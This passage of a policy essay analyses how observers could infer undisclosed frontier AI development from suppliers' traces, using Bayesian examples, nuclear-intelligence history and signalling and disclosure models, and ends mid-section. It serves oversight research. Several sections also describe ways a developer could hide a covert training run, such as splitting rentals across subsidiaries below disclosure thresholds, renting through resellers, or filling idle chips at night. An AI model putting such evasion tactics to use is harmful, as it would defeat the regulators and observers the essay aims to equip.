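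Even with the stronger powers, the IAEA often draws no conclusion. For 2021 it reported that its evaluations of undeclared activity were still under way for 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol in force. An observer of AI companies could usefully also distinguish between having found nothing so far and having looked hard enough to conclude that nothing is there.

### Industry growth and the size of a site

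When the AI industry grows quickly, most commercial traces become weaker evidence of undisclosed development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes governments and leading developers investing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars in very large data centres. A power-line upgrade that was unusual a few years ago at a company with no undisclosed AI project may now be routine.

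Suppose that the detection rate stays at 80 per cent while the false-alarm rate doubles each year.

| Year | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 14% |
| 2 | 10% | 8 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 40% | 2 | 2.0% |

The hidden project has not changed, but by the fourth year the same trace is hardly worth reporting.

The observer could look only for larger upgrades, which would reduce the false alarms but miss smaller projects. Comparing a company with its competitors may work better. A doubling in one cloud provider's chip orders is unremarkable if its competitors' orders have also doubled, but deserves a closer look if they have cut theirs.

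A second difficulty is that evidence of a data centre's size does not by itself show that it hosts a dangerous project. Suppose an observer concludes from electricity records that an anonymous warehouse is a large AI data centre. If 2 per cent of such data centres host an undisclosed project, the probability that this one does is 2 per cent. Further evidence of its size won't raise that probability unless undisclosed projects tend to occupy larger buildings than disclosed ones. If one in ten undisclosed projects were dangerous, the probability that the building hosts a dangerous one would be 0.2 per cent.

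Baker notes that governments generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility undeclared, since the treaty system requires them to declare such facilities. Inspectors who treat an undeclared facility as a sign of a weapons programme will therefore very rarely raise a false alarm. AI companies have no comparable general duty to declare their large clusters, so an unannounced cluster may be only a commercial secret.

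### Where the prior could come from

An observer's prior can affect their final belief more than the trace does. The next table varies only the prior and keeps the detection rate at 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

| Prior | After silence | After one trace | After two independent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | 97% |

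Two observers could agree about everything the suppliers did and still disagree about whether a project exists, because they started with different priors. They may also mean different things by "undisclosed development". If the term includes any model used internally before its announcement, the prior for a leading developer is high at most times, as GPT-4 and Mythos suggest. A prior of 1 per cent or less makes more sense for a secret site or an illegal training run.

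Observers could ask forecasters, but forecasters disagree. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about such projects.

An observer can also start from history. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies could search for covert AI projects with methods like those they once used against secret weapons programmes, beginning with the people and organisations most likely to break the rules. The record of those earlier searches gives rough base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases.

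Of the roughly 185 countries that have promised under the NPT not to acquire the bomb, seven pursued it while bound by the treaty, or about 4 per cent over half a century. If each effort lasted ten years, which is a guess, the share of countries with a programme at any given moment would have been a little under 1 per cent. This is close to the prior in the running example only by coincidence. Many of those countries also lacked the industry to attempt a bomb. If only 50 could have tried, the share at any given moment would be nearly 3 per cent, and starting from that share, one power-line application would raise the probability to almost a third. The count also leaves out undiscovered programmes.

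An observer applying the nuclear figure to AI should treat it as a first guess and revise it for the particular company and rule. Companies outnumber countries and may face smaller penalties for secrecy, which would tend to raise the prior. But unlike nuclear weapons, powerful AI models have commercial uses, and companies can often develop them openly and legally, which would lower it.

### How accurate nuclear intelligence was

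Researchers can also use the nuclear record to find how often observers raise false alarms, but they have to compare many judgements with what happened. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses. That one loss doesn't show whether the general judged badly or was unlucky.

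The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* does this for 199 US intelligence assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Its accuracy figures imply the following rates.

| Period | Assessments | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 78% | 72% | 1.1 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 77% | 8% | 9.6 |
| Whole period | 199 | 77% | 21% | 3.7 |

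In the late 1950s, a prediction that a country would seek the bomb was almost worthless as evidence, because analysts predicted the same of most countries that didn't. Analysts were also overconfident, as only 6 of the 14 assessments that treated the outcome as certain proved right. By the 1960s they were no better at identifying the countries that would seek the bomb, but they had largely stopped raising false alarms about countries such as Belgium, Italy and Japan.

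Better satellites do not seem to explain why the forecasts improved. The United States introduced its Corona spy satellites in 1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China and India, and the forecasts improved mainly for American allies. Analysts also got little help from photographs of India's nuclear sites when judging whether India intended to build a bomb.

These likelihood ratios are not directly comparable with one for a power line. Each assessment was a final judgement that already included the analysts' own priors, and many assessments were about the same few countries. More than a third were about real cases, a far higher share than a search of ordinary companies would include.

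Researchers disagree about which way intelligence agencies usually err. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programmes and found that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes the opposing view of the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. The direction of error also varies by period. The 1957–58 assessments contain 18 false alarms and 4 misses, while the later ones contain 8 false alarms and 13 misses. Bollfrass also looked at how far programmes had progressed, so his underestimates may include programmes that agencies knew existed.

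Bollfrass calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. But few countries want nuclear weapons, so an analyst who always answered "no" could score just as well. The detection and false-alarm rates are more informative because they measure the two kinds of error separately.

He also found that intelligence agencies were less accurate about programmes that depended heavily on imports than about others, even though buying from foreign suppliers might be expected to expose a programme. American and British intelligence watched A.Q. Khan import equipment for Pakistan's nuclear programme and still underestimated its progress.

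### Iraq in 2003

Observers misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme in both directions. International inspections largely missed an extensive secret programme until 1991, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). In 2002, most US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but American inspectors found no such programme after the 2003 invasion.

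Part of the evidence that Iraq had a nuclear programme came from foreign suppliers, from whom it had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but they were for artillery rockets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 90 per cent chance Iraq would seek such tubes if it had a nuclear programme and a 60 per cent chance if it only wanted rockets. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an analyst who had put the chance of a programme at 50 per cent because of Iraq's history should have raised it only to 60 per cent.

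UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. With the 80 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate used above, this finding should have lowered the probability of such a programme from 60 per cent to 24 per cent. An analyst who thought Iraq could hide almost anything, and so put the detection rate at 10 per cent, would have lowered it only to 59 per cent.

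The low figure would have been reasonable before 1991, when inspectors mostly visited sites Iraq had chosen to declare. By late 2002 they had the right to go anywhere in the country, so a search that found nothing should have counted for much more. Analysts who had learned from the first failure that Iraq was good at hiding things risked explaining away the new evidence. An observer who lowers the assumed detection rate each time a search finds nothing can never discover that a suspicion is false, so it is safer to choose the rate before the search begins.

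## When suppliers' actions reveal what they know and when they hide it

A utility can't avoid leaving a trace when it strengthens a power line, but a cloud provider that finds something troubling in its records can usually choose whether to tell anyone. The chance that outsiders find out therefore depends on what the provider would gain or lose by speaking up. Economists and political scientists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly those made by job applicants, share traders and armed states. Their models help to explain when a supplier's behaviour reveals what it knows, and when suppliers who know a secret behave just like those who don't.

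### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what a state will do, signals and indices. Snyder (2000) explains in *Robert Jervis* that a signal is easy for a state to send, while an index is hard to fake because doing so would take too many resources or because it is too much a part of what the state is. For example, a promise to keep the peace is a signal, but a fuel shortage is an index because a country without fuel can't fight a long war, whatever its leaders announce.

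In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) borrowed these terms but defined them differently. An index is a trait that the employer can see and the job applicant can't change, such as age. A signal is a visible trait that the applicant can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education. He adds that a changeable trait works as an index if changing it wouldn't be worthwhile. For example, someone could buy a house just to impress a lender, but hardly anyone would, so the lender can treat home ownership as an index.

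Many suppliers' actions reveal what they know because faking them would waste money. For example, a utility could build a large power line to an empty warehouse to mislead people, but it has no reason to. Other actions are closer to promises, and some fall in between.

| Supplier's action | Does the supplier mean to inform outsiders? | Cost of doing it misleadingly | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
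| Saying that it knows of no problem | Yes | Almost nothing, unless someone later proves otherwise | A cheap signal |
| Reporting a customer to a regulator | Yes | The customer's business, and perhaps other customers' | A costly signal |
| Ending a large contract | Usually not | The customer's business | Between the two |
| Building a substation for one site | No | The price of the substation | An index |

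A supplier's intentions matter less than one might think, because it can't choose which of its visible actions other people treat as evidence. Rosenstock (2023) makes this point about AI developers who want to look responsible in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, but it also applies to a supplier that would rather not be noticed.

The actions that are hardest to fake, such as building a substation, are weak evidence of what the supplier knows. Cancelling a contract is better evidence, though the supplier may have found a better customer.

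Rosenstock also warns that a signal can lose its meaning once people know how others use it. If regulators began to investigate every cancelled AI contract, a nervous supplier could let its contract expire instead of cancelling it.

### When costly actions separate suppliers

Spence wanted to know when an employer can learn something about an applicant from their education. He assumed that education doesn't improve anyone's work, so it could matter only as a signal. In his example, half the applicants would produce 1 unit of value for the employer and the other half 2 units. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier.

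Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not bother with education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < *y*\* < 2.

The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly. Economists call this separation, and it requires the signal to be easier to acquire for people who have the quality it indicates. If education were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice, which economists call pooling, and the employer would learn nothing.

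An AI supplier could separate itself from others in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator stops inspecting any cloud provider that pays $5 million for an independent audit of its largest customers, and that avoiding inspections is worth $20 million to a provider. A provider with ordinary customers will pay for the audit, but one that hosts a hidden project will not, because the audit would also expose a customer worth $50 million.

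But ordinary customers have secrets too. If they disliked the audit enough to withdraw $25 million of business, no provider would pay for one, and observers couldn't tell from the lack of an audit who was hiding a project. Saddam Hussein had a comparable reason to keep weapons inspectors out of Iraq. He worried that his enemies would use the inspectors' records of the extent and location of his weapons.

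An action can distinguish the innocent from the guilty only if it is easier for the innocent to take, but Spence shows that this isn't sufficient. In his model, if job applicants could get only one or three units of education, one unit wouldn't deter the less productive group and three would deter everyone. Suppliers often have similarly few options. A provider with a mild suspicion may have to either say nothing or give up the whole contract, so it says nothing and its suspicion stays hidden.

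The result also depends on what observers expect. Suppose *y*\* = 1.5 in Spence's example. If the employer assumes that everyone without education is less productive, the two groups separate. But if the employer assumes, with the same education costs, that applicants without education are an average mix, it pays them 1.5. A more productive applicant would get only 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 after paying for education, so nobody gets educated and the employer never sees evidence against its assumption. Similarly, audits may be missing because the regulator treats their absence as normal.

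Pooling can also happen when everyone sends the signal. In the same example, if the employer asks for less than 0.5 units of education and assumes the worst of anyone without it, all the applicants will get it. Similarly, if a compliance certificate is cheap, every cloud provider might buy one, and observers would learn nothing from it.

### A supplier decides whether to report

Suppose a supplier has discovered that a customer is running a risky AI project in secret. The supplier can report the customer, quietly end the contract, or carry on as before. An outside observer sees only what the supplier does.

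In this example, which uses invented figures, the authorities pay a supplier $2 million for reporting undisclosed AI development. They fine it $100 million if they later find out that it knew and said nothing. The chance of this is 10 per cent if the supplier keeps supplying the developer, so the expected fine is $10 million. If it quietly stops, the chance falls to 2 per cent. A supplier that reports also loses $3 million of business from other customers, who would prefer a supplier that keeps secrets.

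The supplier will report, rather than carry on, if

reward + expected penalty for silence > business lost.

The left-hand side is $12 million. The next table shows the calculations for all three choices with a small customer, who brings in $5 million of profit, and a very large one, who brings in $300 million.

| Choice | Small customer ($ million) | Very large customer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
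| Report | 2 − 5 − 3 = −6 | 2 − 300 − 3 = −301 |
| Withdraw quietly | −5 − 2 = −7 | −300 − 2 = −302 |
| Carry on | −10 | −10 |

The supplier reports the small customer and keeps working for the large one. It would report the large customer only if the fine were more than $3 billion. A fine of $100 million would not change its decision even if discovery were certain.

The reward is small compared with the other sums, but it determines whether the supplier reports the small customer. Without it, reporting would cost the supplier $8 million and quiet withdrawal only $7 million, so the supplier would leave without explanation and the observer would see just another contract end.

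Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of a hidden project at 1 per cent, suppliers discover 60 per cent of such projects, and they mistakenly report 1 per cent of innocent small customers. A report about a small customer is then 60 times as likely if there is a project, so it raises the probability to about 38 per cent. Silence about a small customer lowers it to 0.4 per cent. Suppliers never report very large customers, so silence about one leaves the probability at 1 per cent.

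This result is worrying because the largest projects may well be the most dangerous. An observer who has seen that suppliers usually report what they find about small customers would be badly wrong to assume that a supplier's silence about a huge customer means it found nothing.

A supplier's incentive to stay silent depends on how much business it would lose by reporting a customer, which doesn't always match the customer's size. Suppliers that would lose little may often be the ones that know least. A utility risks little by reporting a data centre, which can't easily switch to another electricity network, but the utility knows only the data centre's electricity load. A firm that tests models for a few developers knows far more, but it could lose most of its income by speaking out.

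A legal duty to report would give suppliers more reason to disclose what they know, because it would raise the expected penalty for staying silent and reduce the business lost by reporting, since customers would gain little by moving to a rival with the same duty. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and that airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to carry them. Keeping reports confidential would further reduce the risk to suppliers, but then only the authorities would learn what the reports contained.

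Reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. Spence left it out of his model because job applicants appear in the market too rarely to build one. A cloud provider, however, deals with the same regulators and customers for years, so it has reason to avoid sending regulators false reports and becoming known among customers as an informer.

### What silence can mean

In the reporting game, silence is uninformative when nobody would speak, but in other circumstances it can be very bad news. Suppose every cloud provider has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it can account for the use of its chips. A provider may publish its score or keep it private, but it can't forge one. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls this a verifiable information game, because each type of player has a signal that no other type can send.

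Suppose the scores are spread evenly, so that observers at first assume a silent provider has an average score of 50. Every provider with a higher score then publishes it. The silent ones now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes as well, and the average falls again. This continues until only a provider with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If it worked for AI suppliers, a regulator would hardly need to compel disclosure.

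Unravelling depends on observers knowing that the provider has a score to publish. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that it stops if some firms have no information, because a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. For example, suppose 1 per cent of providers host a hidden project. A provider that checks its customers thoroughly and finds nothing publishes the result. A provider that finds a project stays silent, as does one that has never checked.

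| Share of providers that check | Probability that a silent provider hosts a project |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.1% |

In the first row of the table, all providers check, so any provider that stays silent has a project. If just one in ten doesn't check, as in the next row, more than nine out of ten silent providers have no project. In a group of 1,000 providers, the silent ones would be 10 with projects and 99 without projects that had never checked.

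Dye's argument also suggests why a supplier might avoid finding out what its customers do. A supplier that never checks can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Macquarie's loan to Nscale partly removed this excuse by requiring Nscale to monitor its customer. A rule that requires suppliers to check, and lets the regulator confirm that they did, could therefore make their silence much more informative.

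Unravelling also stops if it is costly to disclose, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Return to the scores, and suppose that publishing one costs a provider the equivalent of 20 points, perhaps because customers object. If *t* is the score at which a provider is indifferent, the silent providers are spread between 0 and *t* and average *t*/2. The provider at the boundary gains *t* − *t*/2 by publishing, which must equal the cost:

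*t*/2 = 20, so *t* = 40.

Two-fifths of the providers stay silent. Most of them have scores well above the worst, so an observer who assumes the worst of each one will usually be wrong. If publishing loses a provider 50 points or more, no provider gains by publishing, and an observer learns nothing from silence.

Disclosing what it knows could do an AI supplier great harm, because the secrets belong to its customer. Grossman and Milgrom were thinking mainly of sellers who know the quality of their own goods, and a seller with excellent goods wants to disclose that. But a cloud provider may have promised its customer confidentiality, even if the customer has done nothing wrong.

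### Suppliers who copy one another

If several suppliers drop the same developer, some may be copying the others without having found anything wrong themselves. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how people who see what others have done may sensibly ignore their own information and copy them. They called the result an informational cascade, more commonly known as herding.

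Suppose newspaper reports have led suppliers to think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has an illegal project. Each supplier has private information that is right 70 per cent of the time, and each will leave if it thinks a project is more likely than not. The first supplier's information points to a project, so it leaves. The second supplier's does too, and it also leaves.

The third supplier has reassuring information, but it can infer from the first two suppliers' departures that both had worrying information, which together outweighs its own. It leaves too, and so does every supplier after it, whatever their own information suggests. An observer who sees ten suppliers leave therefore learns only what the first two knew.

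Each worrying piece of information is 2.3 times as likely (0.7 ÷ 0.3) if the project exists as if it doesn't. Two pieces raise the odds that the project exists by a factor of about 5, whereas ten would raise them by a factor of nearly 5,000. Even if there were no project, there would be a 9 per cent chance that the first two suppliers were both misinformed, which would be enough to start the cascade.

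Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows they rest on little information. The suppliers that left might come back if one with much better information, such as the one that hosts the developer's chips, publicly chose to stay.

When hidden projects are rare, suppliers may herd in the opposite direction and all do nothing. Suppose the starting probability is 1 per cent instead of 50. A supplier with worrying information should then put the chance of a project at about 2.3 per cent, which is far too low to justify leaving, so it carries on. The next supplier learns nothing from this and also carries on, as do all the rest.

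Yet the suppliers may know a great deal between them. If there is a project and 20 suppliers deal with the developer, about 14 should have worrying information and 6 reassuring information. Someone who could see all 20 pieces would put the probability of a project at about 90 per cent, if the pieces were independent. But an observer who watches only the suppliers' actions sees nothing unusual. This is a good argument for a central body that collects suppliers' mild suspicions. Seferis and Fist want something similar for cloud providers' records of divided training runs.

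Suppliers don't actually decide one at a time, and they often can't see one another's contracts. Herding seems most likely among banks and other lenders, who often take part in the same loans and notice when a competitor pulls out. An observer can use the order of events to help tell herding from independent judgement. The first supplier to leave provides the best evidence because it had no one to copy.

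### Trading on what a supplier knows

Someone who knows a supplier's secret might buy or sell shares, and the share price might then reveal the secret, as lithium share prices revealed one to Alchian. But the trader has a strong incentive to prevent this, because the profit disappears once others work out the secret.

In 1985, Albert Kyle described how a trader would profit from private information. Suppose a share trades at $100, and one trader has learned that it is worth $110. Other people are buying and selling for unrelated reasons, and the dealers who set the price see only the total of all orders. If the trader buys too much, the price will rise enough to erase the profit. In Kyle's simplest model, which has one round of trading, the trader does best to buy just enough to move the price halfway, to $105 on average.

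The unrelated orders hide what the trader knows from the observer. If a share's price typically differs from its true value by $10, unrelated orders in the model also typically move the price by $5, so an observer who sees a $5 rise can't tell whether someone knew something. With more rounds of trading, the trader spreads the purchases out, and the price moves slowly toward the true value until the news becomes public.

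Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that share prices must leave out enough of what informed traders know for research to be worth its cost. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay to find out what anyone could read from the price for free, and prices would then have no information to reveal. For example, an investment fund that buys satellite pictures of data centres may know more about a site than any journalist does, and it will probably keep quiet until it has finished trading.

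An employee of a chip supplier who trades on a customer's secret may be breaking the law, which is another reason to trade little or not at all.

### Suppliers who own part of the developer

Some of the suppliers that know most about AI developers also invest in them. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. All three suppliers have invested in the developers they sell computing power to.

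An investor may receive financial reports and technical plans that an ordinary supplier would never see, so it is more likely to find out about a hidden project. It also has more to lose by reporting one. Suppose a cloud provider owns 10 per cent of a developer, and exposure of an illegal project would reduce the developer's value by $20 billion. The provider's stake would lose $2 billion. If the provider stays silent and there is a 10 per cent chance that the project comes to light anyway, its expected loss is $200 million. The stake therefore adds $1.8 billion to the cost of reporting, which is far larger than every other figure in the earlier example except the largest fine.

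An investor who learned early of a secret project might plausibly press the developer to stop it, because a serious accident could destroy the whole investment. But the investor would have good reason to do this in private, so outsiders might see nothing, or see only that the developer had delayed a product.

An investor's silence is therefore very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A report from an investor, however, would be unusually strong evidence of a problem, because the investor would be unlikely to give up $1.8 billion over a vague suspicion. Observers should be more careful with accusations from a supplier that has invested in a rival developer, since it might profit from a false alarm.

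A developer that runs its own cloud has no independent supplier to report it. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape the rules by classing its work as internal. They also cite inquiries into the partnerships by the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. These inquiries concern competition, but an authority investigating a partnership can ask for documents that neither partner would publish.

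### Developers who expect to be watched

The discussion so far has treated the developer as passive, but a developer will also consider what its suppliers might reveal before it decides whether to hide anything. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a similar problem between states, in which one state may arm itself and a rival may attack first to prevent it. If the rival can see whether the state is arming, the threat of attack deters the state and there is no war. If the state might be able to arm undetected, it may be tempted to do so before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack even without conclusive evidence.

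Some states wouldn't arm in any case. In the paper's online appendix, Debs and Monteiro (2016) write that the effect of arming is smaller than its cost if

δ [*w*<sub>T</sub>(1) − *w*<sub>T</sub>(0)] ≤ *k*.

Here *w*<sub>T</sub>(1) and *w*<sub>T</sub>(0) are what the state could expect from a war with and without the new weapons, *k* is the cost of the weapons, and δ discounts later gains. A developer can similarly compare the advantage of a secret model with the cost of training it.

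As a simplified example, suppose a hidden training run is worth $10 million to a developer if it stays secret and costs it $30 million if inspectors find it. The developer has an incentive to attempt the run only if its chance of escaping detection is above 75 per cent. Suppose also that traces in suppliers' activity never raise false alarms and always lead to an inspection.

If suppliers expose 25 per cent of hidden runs, no developer gains by hiding one, and the regulator never has to inspect a company without evidence. If they expose only 10 per cent, hiding becomes worthwhile. To remove the temptation, the regulator has to inspect one in six of the companies about which it has heard nothing, which brings the chance of escape back down to

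0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75.

Nearly all inspections made without evidence would find nothing. Suppose, as before, that an inspection is worthwhile if the probability of a project exceeds 1 in 21. Inspecting everyone would be a waste, because no developer would then hide anything, but developers would start hiding projects if the regulator inspected nobody. The two sides can settle between these extremes, where 1 in 21 of the companies with no trace of a project is hiding one. Twenty of every 21 of these inspections would then be of innocent companies.

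Suppliers' reports can be valuable even if they miss most hidden projects. In this example, raising their detection rate from 10 to 25 per cent means the regulator never needs to inspect without evidence. A mistaken inspection wastes only some time and money, so the regulator also has a much easier problem than the states in the original model, which could start a war by mistake and be unable to undo it.

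In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply signalling to AI by examining how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A cloud provider's position is different because it has evidence about someone else's intentions rather than its own, and it might prefer that nobody draw conclusions from its actions.

One method Patell and Guest discuss is "tying hands", which means making a promise that would be damaging to break. They argue that it faces what they call the power shift problem, because the damage has to exceed what even an aggressive state would gain by breaking the promise, and powerful AI might make those gains enormous. Such a state could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its word. Penalties for silent suppliers have the same weakness. A fine that makes a cloud provider report a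 customer worth $5 million today may have no effect once the customer's secret model is earning billions and the provider is sharing in the profits.

The other difficulty Patell and Guest describe is that intentions change, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. A customer can change its plans even faster. A cloud provider might examine a developer's work thoroughly and truthfully publish that it found nothing wrong, but the developer could begin a secret training run on the same chips the following week.

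## How opacity weakens the evidence

A supplier's action can be honest and costly and still reveal little, because outsiders may not know who the customer is or what it is doing. Opacity is whatever hides these facts. A developer may also do part of its work without any outside supplier, which leaves no supplier to watch. A regulator can order a supplier to name its customer, but the supplier can't describe work it has never seen.

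### Customers without names

US accounting rules require a company to report its revenue from any customer that provides 10 per cent or more of the total, but they have never required it to name the customer. The SEC, which sets further rules for companies that sell shares to the public, used to require them to name such a customer if losing it would seriously harm the company. It kept that rule in *Segment Reporting* in the late 1990s.

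The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) replaced the specific requirements for describing a business with a list of examples. The current wording, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100*, covers dependence on customers but does not expressly require companies to name them. A company may still have to name a customer if investors could not understand the business otherwise, but the company decides this itself.

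Many companies now identify customers by letter instead of by name. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave received 30 per cent of its revenue from Customer B and 24 per cent from Customer A. A year earlier, Customer A had provided 67 per cent. CoreWeave warns that a letter may stand for different customers in different periods, so an observer can't use the letters to follow one customer over time, or conclude from these figures that any one customer was renting less.

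A company need not list customers that account for less than 10 per cent of its revenue. CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter was $3.66 billion, so a customer could have spent almost $366 million without being listed. At Datasection's price of $3.09 an hour per chip, that customer could rent about 54,000 B200 chips for the quarter. Under the same assumptions as before, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California's threshold, in about 25 days.

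### Contracts that outlast the test

The 10 per cent test covers revenue from a single reporting period, but AI contracts often run for many years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding It Up* that Nscale had contracts worth $103.4 billion at the end of August 2026, or 3,133 times its revenue for 2025. Only $2.6 billion of that was active. The test misses any customer that has promised billions but not yet started paying.

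The data-centre company Applied Digital signed an 18-year lease with a large cloud company that it declined to name. Realtid's *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* puts the lease at 150 MW and about $5.4 billion, with the first capacity due in the first half of 2028. Applied Digital announced the deal itself. If it had not, the customer test would probably have revealed nothing until the rent began.

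Companies must also report how much contracted revenue they have yet to earn, but they can give it as a total. Oracle's total was $664 billion at the end of August, nearly ten times its annual revenue. A secret contract the size of Applied Digital's would be less than 1 per cent of that total.

This gap matters less when a company wants to publicise its customers. Nscale's share-offering documents, for example, named Anthropic and Microsoft, whose agreements could account for about 85 per cent of its contracted total. Customers that ask for secrecy are the most likely to stay hidden.

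### Confidentiality clauses, resellers and subsidiaries

A customer can ask for a confidentiality clause in the contract, but these clauses usually exempt anything the law requires the supplier to disclose, which can include the customer's name. The SEC does let companies black out parts of the contracts they file if publishing those parts would help competitors.

A reseller also hides who is using a cloud provider's computers. If the provider sells a large block of computing time to a reseller, which divides it among 20 developers, the provider can truthfully report the reseller as its customer. The provider may not know the developers' names, so a regulator would also have to ask the reseller.

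Subsidiaries can also obscure a customer's identity, as Spring did for ByteDance in the Nscale case. Accounting rules treat companies under common control as one customer, but only if the supplier knows about the connection. A developer that rents through several apparently unrelated companies could keep each one's share of the supplier's revenue below the 10 per cent disclosure threshold.

The effect on an observer's belief can be large. In the power-line example, one trace raised the probability of a hidden project from 1 per cent to 14 per cent. Now suppose that the trace concerns an unnamed customer who is equally likely to be any one of ten developers. For each developer there is a one in ten chance that the 14 per cent applies, and otherwise the probability remains at 1 per cent:

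0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.3%.

The observer still has good reason to think that something may be happening somewhere, but very little reason to suspect any particular developer.

### Which companies withhold names

Ellis, Fee and Thomas (2012), in *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers*, studied what American companies disclosed about their customers between 1976 and 2006. They explain that naming customers helps investors but may also help competitors. They found that concern about helping competitors had an important influence on what companies disclosed about large customers.

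Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies in some US states disclosed less about who their customers were after state courts adopted a doctrine that can stop an employee who knows trade secrets from moving to a competitor. This was especially true in industries that new competitors could easily enter. The doctrine made secrets easier to protect, so companies had more reason to keep them.

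Some companies may withhold major customers' names to hide bad deals. Akamah's *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* examined 3,866 American companies between 1999 and 2013 and found that they withheld these names 42 per cent of the time. They did so more often in industries with many private companies, which do not have to publish similar information. This pattern was stronger among companies with unusually profitable customer relationships, which had something to protect from competitors. It was also stronger among those with unusually unprofitable relationships, and Akamah concludes that their managers were using competition as an excuse for secrecy.

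An unnamed customer is therefore weak evidence of a hidden project. Even if every customer with a hidden project stayed anonymous, and 42 per cent of ordinary large customers did too, a customer with a project would be only 2.4 times as likely to be anonymous as one without. Anonymity would then raise the probability of a hidden project from, say, 1 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Akamah's data also predate the SEC's 2020 change, so anonymity may be more common now.

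Outsiders can rarely identify the customers that suppliers leave unnamed. Akamah reports that Ellis and colleagues searched news archives and company filings for 188 unnamed customers and identified only 10. Akamah identified others from bankruptcy filings, because a bankrupt company has to list its main unsecured creditors, which may include its suppliers. When a customer got into trouble, its supplier's share price followed the customer's less closely if the supplier had not named the customer, apparently because investors did not know the name either.

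### Work that nobody outside can see

Even when the customer's name is public, encryption may hide what the customer is doing. Cloud customers routinely encrypt data they store or send, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to compute with it. In confidential computing, the chip decrypts the data only inside the trusted execution environment described earlier, a protected area that the cloud provider can't read. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, but it is far too slow for training large models.

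Encryption has a limited effect because the provider still has its billing and power records, though the provider may lose some finer measurements. On the H100, for instance, Nvidia switches off the performance counters in confidential mode so that nobody can use them to spy on the work. A provider that wanted those counts to estimate utilisation would have to rely on cruder readings.

Sharing a cluster among several jobs hides work from people outside the building. Suppose a developer's public service keeps 90,000 chips busy in the afternoon but only 50,000 at night. The developer could use 30,000 of the idle chips for secret training every night. The electric utility would see a steadier load, but this would be weak evidence of secret training, because any sensible company would try to fill its idle chips, even if only with routine research.

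Outsiders often don't know which chips produced which known model, so they can't subtract all the known work from a supplier's total to see what is left. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for this information in the documents accompanying the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found no usable information about the hardware for more than 40 per cent of the models. Many developers may simply not have bothered to mention their chips, and the automated search may have missed some who did, so the gap does not mean that developers were hiding anything.

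These are also models that anyone can download. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's list of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38 per cent of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose which chips they used for which model.

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's answers which hardware is running it, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Neither this method nor the kind of analysis Unemployment Labs did on DeepSeek's weights works on a model that stays private.

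### Developers with fewer outside suppliers

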